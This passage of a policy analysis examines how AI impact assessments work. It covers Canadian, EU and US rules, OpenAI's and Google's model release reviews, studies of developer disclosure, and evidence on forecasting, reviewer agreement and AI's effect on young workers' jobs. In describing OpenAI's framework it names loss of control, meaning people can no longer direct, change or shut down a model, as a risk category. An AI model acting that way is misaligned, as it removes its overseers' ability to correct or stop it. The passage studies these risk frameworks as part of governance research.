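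Deployers can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, which could avoid a lot of duplicated work. Pilots of a comparable Dutch assessment suggest that public bodies want this. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended streamlining assessments between organisations, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm, and called for a community where they could share lessons. The risk is that a small town will copy a big city's answers about staffing and oversight along with its description of the software.

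Article 27 does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the changes to sustained industry pressure and to concern that the EU would not have its guidance ready in time. The second reason is fair, but the delay means nobody can yet compare Article 27's compliance record with Canada's.

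### The US memorandum and the international standard

US federal agencies have had a similar duty since March 2024, when OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which required them to assess AI that affects people's rights or safety by December of that year. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to comply. The newer memorandum applies to high-impact AI, whose output an agency uses as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, the agency must write an assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system has to review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk.

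The memorandum has no points or levels, but its decision rule is strict. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. That officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so the strength of the rule depends a good deal on how often these officers refuse their colleagues' waiver requests.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is voluntary guidance from the two main international standards bodies on how to carry out and document an AI impact assessment. It covers how a system's intended and foreseeable uses affect individuals, groups and society. A company could use it to decide what to document and when. The standard can't give anyone the authority to stop a launch, so the company would have to assign that authority itself or wait for a law to do so.

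### When nobody knows the uses

Suppose the manager with the blank page filled in Canada's questionnaire for her new model. She could answer many of the questions about the data and the algorithm. But the decision and impact parts, worth 60 of the 169 points, are about a particular decision and the people it affects. People will use her model for almost anything, so she would often have to answer that she doesn't know, and under the instructions those answers would get the lowest score. Her model could therefore get a lower impact level than a tool that one office uses for one benefit.

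She could still use the same timing. An assessment at the design stage would come before the company has spent the money, and a second one before launch would show whether the first still holds. She could also use the scope guide's rule that a department must treat an existing system as new, and reassess it, if it offers the system to a different group of clients or uses it for a different service. A company could do the same when it opens a chatbot to children or sells a model to police forces for the first time. It wouldn't need to predict every use in advance, because it could recognize a new one when it signs the contract.

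The company could also set the duties for each level in advance, as Canada does, so that nobody negotiates them just before a launch. But it would have to base the levels on different factors, such as what the model can do and how many people will have access to it.

Much of the remaining work would fall to the deployers. A bank that builds a loan tool on the model knows who its customers are and what happens to them after a refusal, but it needs the developer to explain how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. The EU's separate duties for general-purpose models require developers to provide some of this information. People who use the chatbot at home have no bank or benefits office to make an assessment for them.

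Even if every deployer did a careful assessment, some effects would go unnoticed. Ten thousand schools could each assess an AI tutor and find a small, acceptable effect on how their pupils learn to write, but no school could see what happens when most of a country's children learn to write from the same tutor.

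## Societal impact in frontier model release reviews

A frontier model has too many uses for its developer to assess one by one, so most large developers test what the model can do, concentrating on a few abilities that could contribute to a disaster. In their release reviews, they give much less attention to effects on schools, jobs or public debate, which outsiders usually learn about only if the company chooses to publish something.

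### How a release review works

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out one such review from start to finish. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework, including where it goes further than the law.

The review starts with a list of dangers. OpenAI currently looks for four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm in each area, and for three of them they also describe tiers of ability. For example, a model at the second CBRN tier could give someone with only basic technical training enough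 help to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the third tier could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

OpenAI then tests the model, starting with large-scale evaluations that measure rough proxies for the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

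The company then adds safeguards and judges the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, along with foreseeable conditions in which their reasoning might no longer hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the framework doesn't identify who makes the final decision. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs deployment.

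OpenAI records the results in a model report and publishes details in a system card or similar document at launch. It then monitors use, investigates incidents, and considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models.

This review has all five parts, including some follow-up and a rule that can stop a launch, which is more than most grant or conference reviews have. Its weakest part is probably the assessor, because the people judging the risk work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts, which leaves the choice to the company.

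Google has used a similar process. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, a group outside the development team ran the final tests on data it had kept from that team, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the tests. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and informed the release decision. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names a different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, as the one that approves model releases.

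Suppose the company of the manager with the blank page followed OpenAI's process. It would have to delay the launch until it had better safeguards if experts found that the new model could help a novice make a known nerve agent. But if a colleague suspected that the model would leave a generation of pupils unable to write an essay, there would be no test or tier for that risk, and nobody would be responsible for deciding whether it was acceptable.

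### Google's impact assessments

Google has come much closer to what the manager needs. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how a responsible-development team at Google DeepMind assessed "societal benefits and harms". The team drew on published research, outside experts and the company's own ethics researchers, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed its work.

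The team considered whether the models might produce sexual, violent or hateful material, endanger children, or misrepresent groups of people, and then designed tests for those problems. It also analysed whether someone could use the models for surveillance, since they can describe images and video, and considered wider environmental and economic effects.

A second team assessed each product before launch, since the same model can cause different problems in a chatbot than in a coding tool. Google used these assessments, together with test results, to choose safeguards and inform deployment decisions. For example, it told users of its Gemini Advanced chatbot to double-check answers and not to rely on them as medical, legal or financial advice.

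On paper, Google's process is a societal impact assessment inside a release review, with named assessors and a link to the decision. But the published account has little detail on societal effects. It mentions environmental and economic effects in half a sentence and gives no conclusion about either. The benefits it lists are mostly generic, such as helping people process information more efficiently. It also doesn't show whether the assessment ever delayed a launch or led Google to hold back a feature, or whether the wider effects mattered at all once the team had turned the other effects into tests.

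The later reports cover societal impact more briefly. *Gemma* (2024), on a family of open models that anyone can download, repeats the aim of managing "foreseeable downstream societal impacts" and describes the benefits of openness. *Gemma 2* (2024) has a short "Impact assessment" section, which weighs those benefits against deepfakes, disinformation and other misuse. Google concluded that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed.

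That may well have been true, since someone who wants to produce disinformation gains little from a second-best model. But any developer that is not in the lead can make this argument, so it has the same weakness as the NeurIPS authors' argument about their subfields.

In 2025, Google still followed part of its earlier procedure. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the council reviewed "initial ethics and safety assessments" of new abilities during development, when its advice could still influence the model. For release decisions, the report mentions only the council's review of test results. The 2026 progress report lists seven layers of governance, from research to monitoring, and none is a separate societal impact assessment. It also describes a council of senior managers and board members that discusses the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, but this council advises on strategy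 and does not approve launches. Google may still write impact assessments internally, but outsiders can no longer see most of the little that was visible in 2023.

Documents can also arrive too late to be useful. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a key safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had launched in late March. Critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google then published a six-page model card, but many people were already using the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller report once the model's final version was ready.

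### What developers publish about social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 sets of documents that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored each one from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven kinds of social impact.

On privacy, for example, a report gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject. A statement such as "We check for privacy problems" gets 1. A concrete result, such as how often the model revealed personal information on a named test, gets 2. To get 3, the developer must also explain the test well enough for a reader to understand what the result means. The scale is more lenient for environmental and financial costs, where a developer can get 1 just by naming the type of chip it used.

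All seven dimensions concern base-level evaluation, which measures properties of the model or of how the developer built it. Society-level evaluation examines what happens to people and institutions once the model is in use, including effects on trust, inequality and jobs. For example, measuring how often a model assumes that a nurse is a woman is base-level evaluation, while finding out whether hospitals using the model hire fewer men is society-level evaluation.

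Reuel and colleagues left out the society level because it depends on how people use a model, which developers often don't know. This limit is sensible for their study, but it means a developer could score 3 on every dimension without learning anything about how its model affected people.

The table combines two sets of counts from their appendices. A single third-party study can contribute results for several models.

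| Dimension | Release reports that covered it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The last row concerns the working conditions of people who label training data and screen disturbing material, not jobs lost to AI. Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes by asking it questions, but they can't use this method to find out what the company's contractors in Nairobi earn. If the developer doesn't publish that information, third parties have very little to evaluate.

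On average, first-party evaluations scored 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. The first figure needs some care. It probably includes evaluations that developers published after release, which tend to be more thorough. Using the averages for each sector and the number of models in it, the score at release comes out at about 0.56. (By coincidence, 0.77 is also the release-time average for academic developers.)

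The comparison also favors third-party studies, because a developer's release report gets a 0 for every dimension it leaves out, whereas a third-party study enters the dataset only for the subjects it evaluated. About two thirds of the release-time scores are zeros. Without them, the developers' average would be roughly 1.7, so slightly more than half of the gap comes from omissions and the rest from thinner reporting. The omissions are still a serious problem for anyone who needs the information, but the third parties' lead may be somewhat smaller than the two averages suggest.

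Average scores differed widely between companies. Google had the highest, at 1.30, which is still less than halfway up the scale. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI scored 0 on every dimension for all three of its models in the sample.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure detail, not quality. A badly designed bias test can earn a 3 if the developer documents it fully, while a careful internal study earns a 0 if the company keeps it private. The coding seems fairly reliable, since two people scoring the same item gave it the same score 85 percent of the time.

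### Why reporting declined

Developers used to publish more about some of these subjects. The average environmental score, weighted by the number of models in each quarter, fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023 and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The bias score fell from 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2025.

Part of this decline could come from a change in who was releasing models, since the sample has only 17 models from 2022 and 47 from 2025. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

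Some scores improved in the third quarter of 2025. The overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Reporting on sensitive content and privacy also improved, while the environmental score fell further and the labour score stayed at zero. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few good reports could account for most of the rise. For example, four reports with full marks for bias and seven that left it out would average 1.09. The data end with that quarter, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted into 2026.

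Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, five of them at for-profit companies. One of these five, who works on model design, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person also said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

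Others said they lacked staff and good methods, and that new evaluations take a lot of time to design. A university researcher said companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation, which fits the finding that sensitive content gets the most attention.

Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these motives are. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and in their guide they instructed interviewers to show the charts before asking people to explain the trends, so participants were explaining a decline they had just seen. Still, a lack of methods is a poor explanation for the fall in environmental reporting, because companies had published energy and emissions figures before, and measuring electricity did not become harder in 2023. A lack of methods is a better explanation for the gaps in privacy reporting, since developers never reported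 much in that area.

### What the law puts in scope

If companies often evaluate what regulation forces them to, the scope of the law matters a lot. Two sets of rules now shape release reviews. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

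The Code specifies four systemic risks that signatories have to assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists a much wider range for them to consider, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A release review could therefore cover harm to democratic processes, but it is largely up to the company to identify that harm as a systemic risk of its model.

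The Code gives companies a reason to keep that list short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models, quotes the relevant rule. For each risk a signatory identifies, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company that listed "damage to public debate" would have to decide how much damage a model could do before it moved up a tier, and find a way to measure it, which is harder than leaving the risk off the list.

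OpenAI wrote its framework to cover both the Code and SB 53. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up across many small cases. If a chatbot gives slightly bad financial advice that costs 20 million people $100 each over a year, the total loss is $2 billion, but there is no single incident. Harm from the AI tutor that ten thousand schools adopt separately would be excluded for the same reason. OpenAI's definition isn't limited to events above these thresholds, but its four categories don't cover either example unless someone is trying to manipulate people.

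Manipulation is the category most concerned with society. OpenAI defines it to include influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. It argues that monitoring after deployment may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

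This argument has some merit. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of posts that each look harmless, and a company can spot the pattern only by looking across many accounts. A laboratory test could show that a model writes persuasively, but not whether an honest charity or a foreign intelligence service will use it. However, monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and a developer can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

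Google, by contrast, reports that it has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The threshold concerns a model's ability to systematically and substantially manipulate the people it talks to, in ways that someone could misuse to cause severe harm. A company can test at least part of this ability before release, for example by measuring how far a model shifts volunteers' opinions. The two approaches are compatible, since a company can test how persuasive a model is and also monitor who is using it to persuade.

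OpenAI's approach may also fall short of the Code's rule on tiers, because it identifies manipulation as a systemic risk but publishes no tiers for it. The public document only summarizes the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, so the full framework may include them.

### Should the scope stay narrow?

The best argument for limiting release reviews to a short list of disasters is that reviewers need a clear standard for blocking a model. Experts can test whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a weapon and broadly agree on the result, but they have no comparable test for harm to public debate. A reviewer who had to block releases over that kind of harm might reject a model because she disliked its politics or, more likely, approve every model because she could never prove the harm.

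Some disasters are also irreversible, so it makes sense to use the scarce time before release on these and deal later with problems that society can correct. And a company's employees have no special authority to decide what is good for society. Many people would be uncomfortable if OpenAI withheld a legal and useful product because its staff predicted it would change the labour market for the worse.

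METR's comparison of frontier safety policies offers slight support for the worry that broadening a policy to cover ordinary social harms can make a company less willing to halt a launch. As of December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, and nine included conditions for halting deployment. Only Cohere and NVIDIA listed unlawful discrimination among the harms they covered, and neither was among the nine. Microsoft's policy, which did include halting conditions, covered only CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Two companies are far too few to show that broader coverage led to the lack of halting conditions, and Cohere and NVIDIA differ from the rest in other ways.

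However, the narrow scope is less precise than this argument suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was only 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on specifying how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. OpenAI's newer framework quantifies severe harm but still gives no acceptable probability of causing 50 deaths.

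Aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. But inexperience can't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

Most of the companies also scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. This is a more serious objection to a fixed list, because a review limited to four dangers can't find any others. Such a review is especially likely to miss societal effects, which often depend on uses that nobody planned. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry, much as the *Gemma 2* argument could.

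If the interviewees are right about their employers, companies will also tend to move staff and attention from effects the law leaves out to effects it covers, regardless of how important the omitted effects are. The companies may then have no evidence about the omitted effects, which makes those effects look even less suitable for a release review.

The case for limiting which societal impacts can block a release seems stronger than the case for limiting what developers must disclose. A company can publish how much electricity it used to train a model, what it paid the people who labelled the data, and how the model performs in Swahili compared with English, all without predicting the model's effects on society. It already has this information or can get it before launch, and usually no one else can supply it. Reuel and colleagues recommend requiring developers to disclose such facts and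 giving third parties better access and funding to study the rest.

That would give the manager reliable material for part of her page, but it would not help her with the pupils' essays, because neither her company's records nor a test of the model can show how children will write after years of using it.

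## Predicting and measuring societal impact

If the manager decided to write about the pupils' essays anyway, she would have to forecast how the new model would change the way children write, and several reviewers would have to judge whether her forecast was any good. Anyone checking it five years later would have to separate the model's effect from those of phones, school budgets and rival models, and the company would probably have replaced the model long before then.

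Societal impact is difficult to assess because effects are hard to foresee, judges may disagree, causes are hard to identify and effects can take a long time to appear. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. For example, a panel can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and nobody can confirm that a forecast was correct without knowing what caused the change.

### How accurate impact forecasts have been

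The best evidence on how well impacts can be predicted comes from environmental impact statements, because they contain written predictions about projects that auditors can later visit. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. Only 488 (56 percent) could be checked. Of those, 383 were accurate or nearly accurate and 105 were not.

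The forecasters were therefore correct in 79 percent of their checkable predictions, but only 44 percent of all their predictions were confirmed correct. The second figure probably understates their accuracy, since some of the uncheckable predictions were presumably right. But a prediction that nobody can check doesn't help the next forecaster improve. In preliminary UK results from eight projects, 78 percent of the predictions were qualitative, which may be part of the problem. An auditor can measure whether a road adds five decibels of noise more easily than whether the noise is "noticeable".

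Vagueness can also make a forecast look better than it is. An audit of US statements found few forecasts that were plainly wrong, but only 30 percent of the impacts came close to the forecast without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. The first national audit in Australia covered only important, quantified, testable predictions and found an average accuracy of 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 points. That figure measures how close the predicted values were to the actual ones, so it isn't comparable with the UK success rates. But forecasts seem to do worse when auditors check them against precise criteria.

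Few such audits exist. An undated US research proposal, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, noted that there was little or no information about the accuracy of predictions made under the 1969 Act, despite the time and money spent on them.

Forecasts about AI models will probably be less accurate than these. A quarry stays where it is, and engineers have seen many others. People find uses for a model that its developer never considered, and the developer may change the model every few months. But an AI company can see how people use its product almost immediately, so it could correct a bad forecast much sooner than a quarry owner.

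The manager could at least write predictions that someone can check, such as "Within a year, a quarter of our business customers will use the model to answer their own customers without an employee reading the reply." No outcome could prove "The model may affect employment" wrong. Her lawyers would prefer the vague wording, so a company that wanted checkable predictions would have to require them.

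### How computing researchers look ahead

In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 academic computer scientists at ten North American research universities about whether they try to foresee the consequences of their work. All had built systems as part of their research, and nine had released at least one as a public product or part of one. They generally thought it was important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards quick progress and publication.

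Do and colleagues also distinguish unintended consequences from unanticipated ones. A team that releases a face-recognition tool may not intend for anyone to stalk people with it, but could easily anticipate that someone will. They cite Parvin and Pollock's warning that calling such harms "unintended" can let people avoid responsibility for something entirely foreseeable. An impact requirement can do a lot about harms that a few hours' thought would reveal, but very little about those nobody could have foreseen.

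Industry researchers can also find it hard to predict the societal impact of their work, even though they work near the people who build the products. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 industry researchers, nearly all at large technology companies. Many believed that their research affected society only through products. But they often didn't know when or how a product team would use their work, and had little say in it, so they left responsibility for its effects to the product teams. A product team could in turn assume that the researchers had already considered the risks.

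The researchers also described cultures that put innovation and speed first, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it. Deng and colleagues designed a template and revised it through seven versions with help from these researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. Researchers use it to identify the intended uses of their work, then the people it could affect, then possible benefits and harms, and finally mitigations. Fifteen research interns at one large company then spent a week using it on their own projects.

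The trial tested whether the interns found the template usable and useful, which is a reasonable first step, but it couldn't test whether their forecasts were right. Deng and colleagues didn't analyse the contents of the completed templates, because that would have revealed details of unpublished projects. Full-time researchers were reluctant to take part, some because they feared a competitor might learn of their work and publish first. A company could protect this information by sealing the forecasts for three years, after which the secrets would no longer matter and someone could check the predictions.

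### How far reviewers agree

If two reviewers read the same forecast and reach opposite conclusions, whether an applicant is approved may depend on which reviewer she gets. Inter-rater reliability measures how much reviewers agree, and *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* describes it as the correlation between the scores that different reviewers give the same proposal. At 1, reviewers rank proposals identically, and at 0, one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

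Reviewers' ratings of grant proposals in general have low reliability. Earlier studies estimated it at between 0.17 and 0.37 for a single reviewer. For overall ratings at the Australian Research Council, it was 0.19 in science and 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities.

Averaging the scores of several reviewers helps, because some of their errors cancel out. If one reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k reviewers:

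kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. This means that if a second panel of three scored the same proposals, its average scores would have an expected correlation of 0.56 with the first panel's. NSF's cut in its minimum from three reviews to two would lower the reliability to 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. Reaching 0.8 would take ten reviewers, which no funder is likely to pay for.

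The formula assumes that the reviewers are interchangeable and make independent errors. If all three are physicists who overlook the same things about schools, they will agree more and still be wrong.

Most of the large studies measure agreement on overall scores, so they say little about societal impact in particular. One exception is a test of a scoring guide for NSF's Broader Impacts criterion, reported by Iverson, O'Connell and colleagues, in *The Reliability and Validity of the ARIS Broader Impacts Rubric*. Twenty researchers used it to score four plans on 16 points, and the reliabilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.97, which looks impressive. But these figures are for the average of all 20 researchers, and real panels are much smaller. Running the formula backwards gives the reliability of one reviewer, and running it forwards again gives the reliability of three:

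| What the researchers scored | Mean of 20 (reported) | One reviewer (calculated) | Mean of three (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Description of the target audience | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Links to NSF's target outcomes | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Fit with the audience's needs | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A panel of three would agree quite well on whether a plan has a sensible timetable, but hardly at all on whether it fits the needs of its intended audience. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only four plans, and the researchers were testing a guide with no competing grants at stake. But the pattern makes sense, because the timetable is written in the plan, while the other judgements depend on what the reviewer happens to know about the audience. One researcher admitted that they might mark down a plan for an unfamiliar audience because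 it "just smelled funny".

Claus's *Reviewers' Interpretation and Application of Research Quality Criteria in Grant Peer Review* examined 45 three-person panels that scored large research programmes on food security. Scores for theory of change, the applicants' explanation of how the research would lead to benefits, were inconsistent in 24.4 percent of cases, even by a lenient standard. Reviewers scored from 0 to 3, and a panel counted as consistent if at least two of them agreed and the third was no more than a point away. Three reviewers choosing at random between a 2 and a 3 would therefore always have counted as consistent.

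The European Union's figures look better, but disagreement between reviewers may still decide who gets funded. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found that, across 24,897 proposals, reviewers' scores for the same proposal typically differed by only about 5 points out of 100. If most good proposals score between 80 and 95, 5 points can determine the outcome. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers a later set of 50,727 proposals. All three reviewers were within 10 points of one another in 25 percent of cases, and no two were that close in 12 percent. These are overall scores too, so they don't isolate impact.

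In *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?*, Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues found that reviewers who had worked on earlier rounds of the same European scheme disagreed less with other reviewers, while experience with other schemes made no difference. Reviewers may be learning to recognise good proposals, or just what scores the scheme usually gives. This is an argument for companies to use the same reviewers for several model releases, as long as someone checks that they haven't simply learned to think alike.

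Discussion within a panel also makes reviewers' judgments look more consistent than they are. Pier et al. (2017) had four panels of experienced reviewers discuss the same pool of applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. A unanimous recommendation from a company's review committee is therefore weak evidence that a second committee would agree.

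Reviewers can share a bias as well. *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?* (Ma, Luo and colleagues) found that reviewers at Science Foundation Ireland favoured short-term, tangible impacts, especially commercial ones, and were more concrete about the process of creating impact than about its outcomes. When the same funder added people from outside academia to its panels, the reviews were longer and covered a broader range of impacts. That is a good reason to include outsiders, even though a more varied panel may well agree less.

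### What caused the change

A model's impact is the difference between what happened after its release and what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). Measuring this impact is difficult because nobody can observe the counterfactual. Researchers have to estimate it, usually by looking at people or places that the release affected less.

Societal impact is hard to measure even with excellent data, as the employment of young American workers shows. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent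 in the other three fifths.

If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the other group, it would have risen from 100 to 110. It fell to 89, which is 19 percent below 110, and this is the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. The comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but that explanation might be wrong. They call their result descriptive, not causal, and other things happened to the same jobs in those years. They found an employment gap among young workers, but no comparable gap for older workers in the same occupations and no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and it was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do a task for them instead of helping them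 do it.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute more of the fall in entry-level hiring to remote work than to AI. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the rank correlation is 0.77). Taken separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are included in the same model, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

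The timing gives their argument some support. The newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The economist Joshua Mask separately found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

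However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different answer. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other characteristics of the jobs. One of these was remote work, for which they used Lambert and Schindler's own measure:

| Adjustment | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
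| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | −8.0 points |

Remote work accounts for a small part of the gap here, while education accounts for about half. The last estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, so it is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the unadjusted figure.

It isn't clear that researchers should adjust for education. If graduates were struggling for reasons other than AI, the adjustment corrects an error. But if AI is especially good at the work young graduates do, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

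The two papers also measure different things. A firm's junior share can stay the same if it hires fewer juniors and fewer seniors. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, while the employment gap kept widening into 2026. They don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market either. AI and remote work probably both contributed, but the evidence doesn't justify confidence about how much each did.

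### What one release assessment could have said

An assessor at OpenAI writing about ChatGPT's effect on jobs in November 2022 would not have been able to predict the 19 percent gap. Even if she had predicted it, nobody could yet tell whether she was right about the cause. The payroll study also measures exposure to language models in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to any one model.

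The effect of a single model is hard to define when several similar models are on the market. Suppose five companies sell equally good models and one of them withdraws. Its customers switch to the other four, and almost nothing changes. By the usual definition, each model has had nearly no impact, even if the five together have prevented many people from getting their first job. An honest assessor at each company could report a negligible effect, and a reader who added up the five reports would wrongly conclude that the combined effect was also negligible. Assessors should therefore estimate the effect of all such models together, and separately estimate what their own company's release adds.

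Still, the assessor could have usefully listed tasks that the model did about as well as a beginner, named the occupations that consist largely of those tasks, and chosen junior hiring as a measure to track. Most importantly, she could have promised to publish data on how people use the model. The finding about AI doing tasks for people depends on such data, which Anthropic publishes about its model Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index. Without it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have had only estimates of what AI could do in each job, with no record of what people asked it to do.

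### Waiting for the impact to happen

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The UK judges research after much longer delays through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The country's higher education funding bodies periodically grade university research and use the grades to distribute about £2 billion a year.

For the impact part, universities submit short case studies of effects that have already occurred outside academia. Panels of academics and people who use research grade each one from unclassified to four stars, judging its reach and significance. Reach is how widely the impact spread among the people it could have affected, and significance is how much difference it made to them. A treatment for a rare disease can therefore score well if it helps most patients who have it.

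REF 2021 counted impact that occurred between August 2013 and the end of 2020, but the research behind it could date from as early as 2000. A university could get credit for a 2001 paper that changed hospital practice in 2015. Few AI models will stay in use for anywhere near 14 years, so a company that waited that long would be assessing models it no longer sold, though it could still learn something for its next one.

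Impact counted for 20 percent of the REF result in 2014 and 25 percent in 2021, and the plan for REF 2029 keeps it at 25 percent, now under the heading of engagement and impact. This gives societal impact a fixed weight, which NSF has never done. The consultancy Technopolis estimated that REF 2021 cost about £471 million in total. RAND Europe estimated that the impact part of the 2014 exercise alone cost universities about £55 million, with a typical case study costing £7,500.

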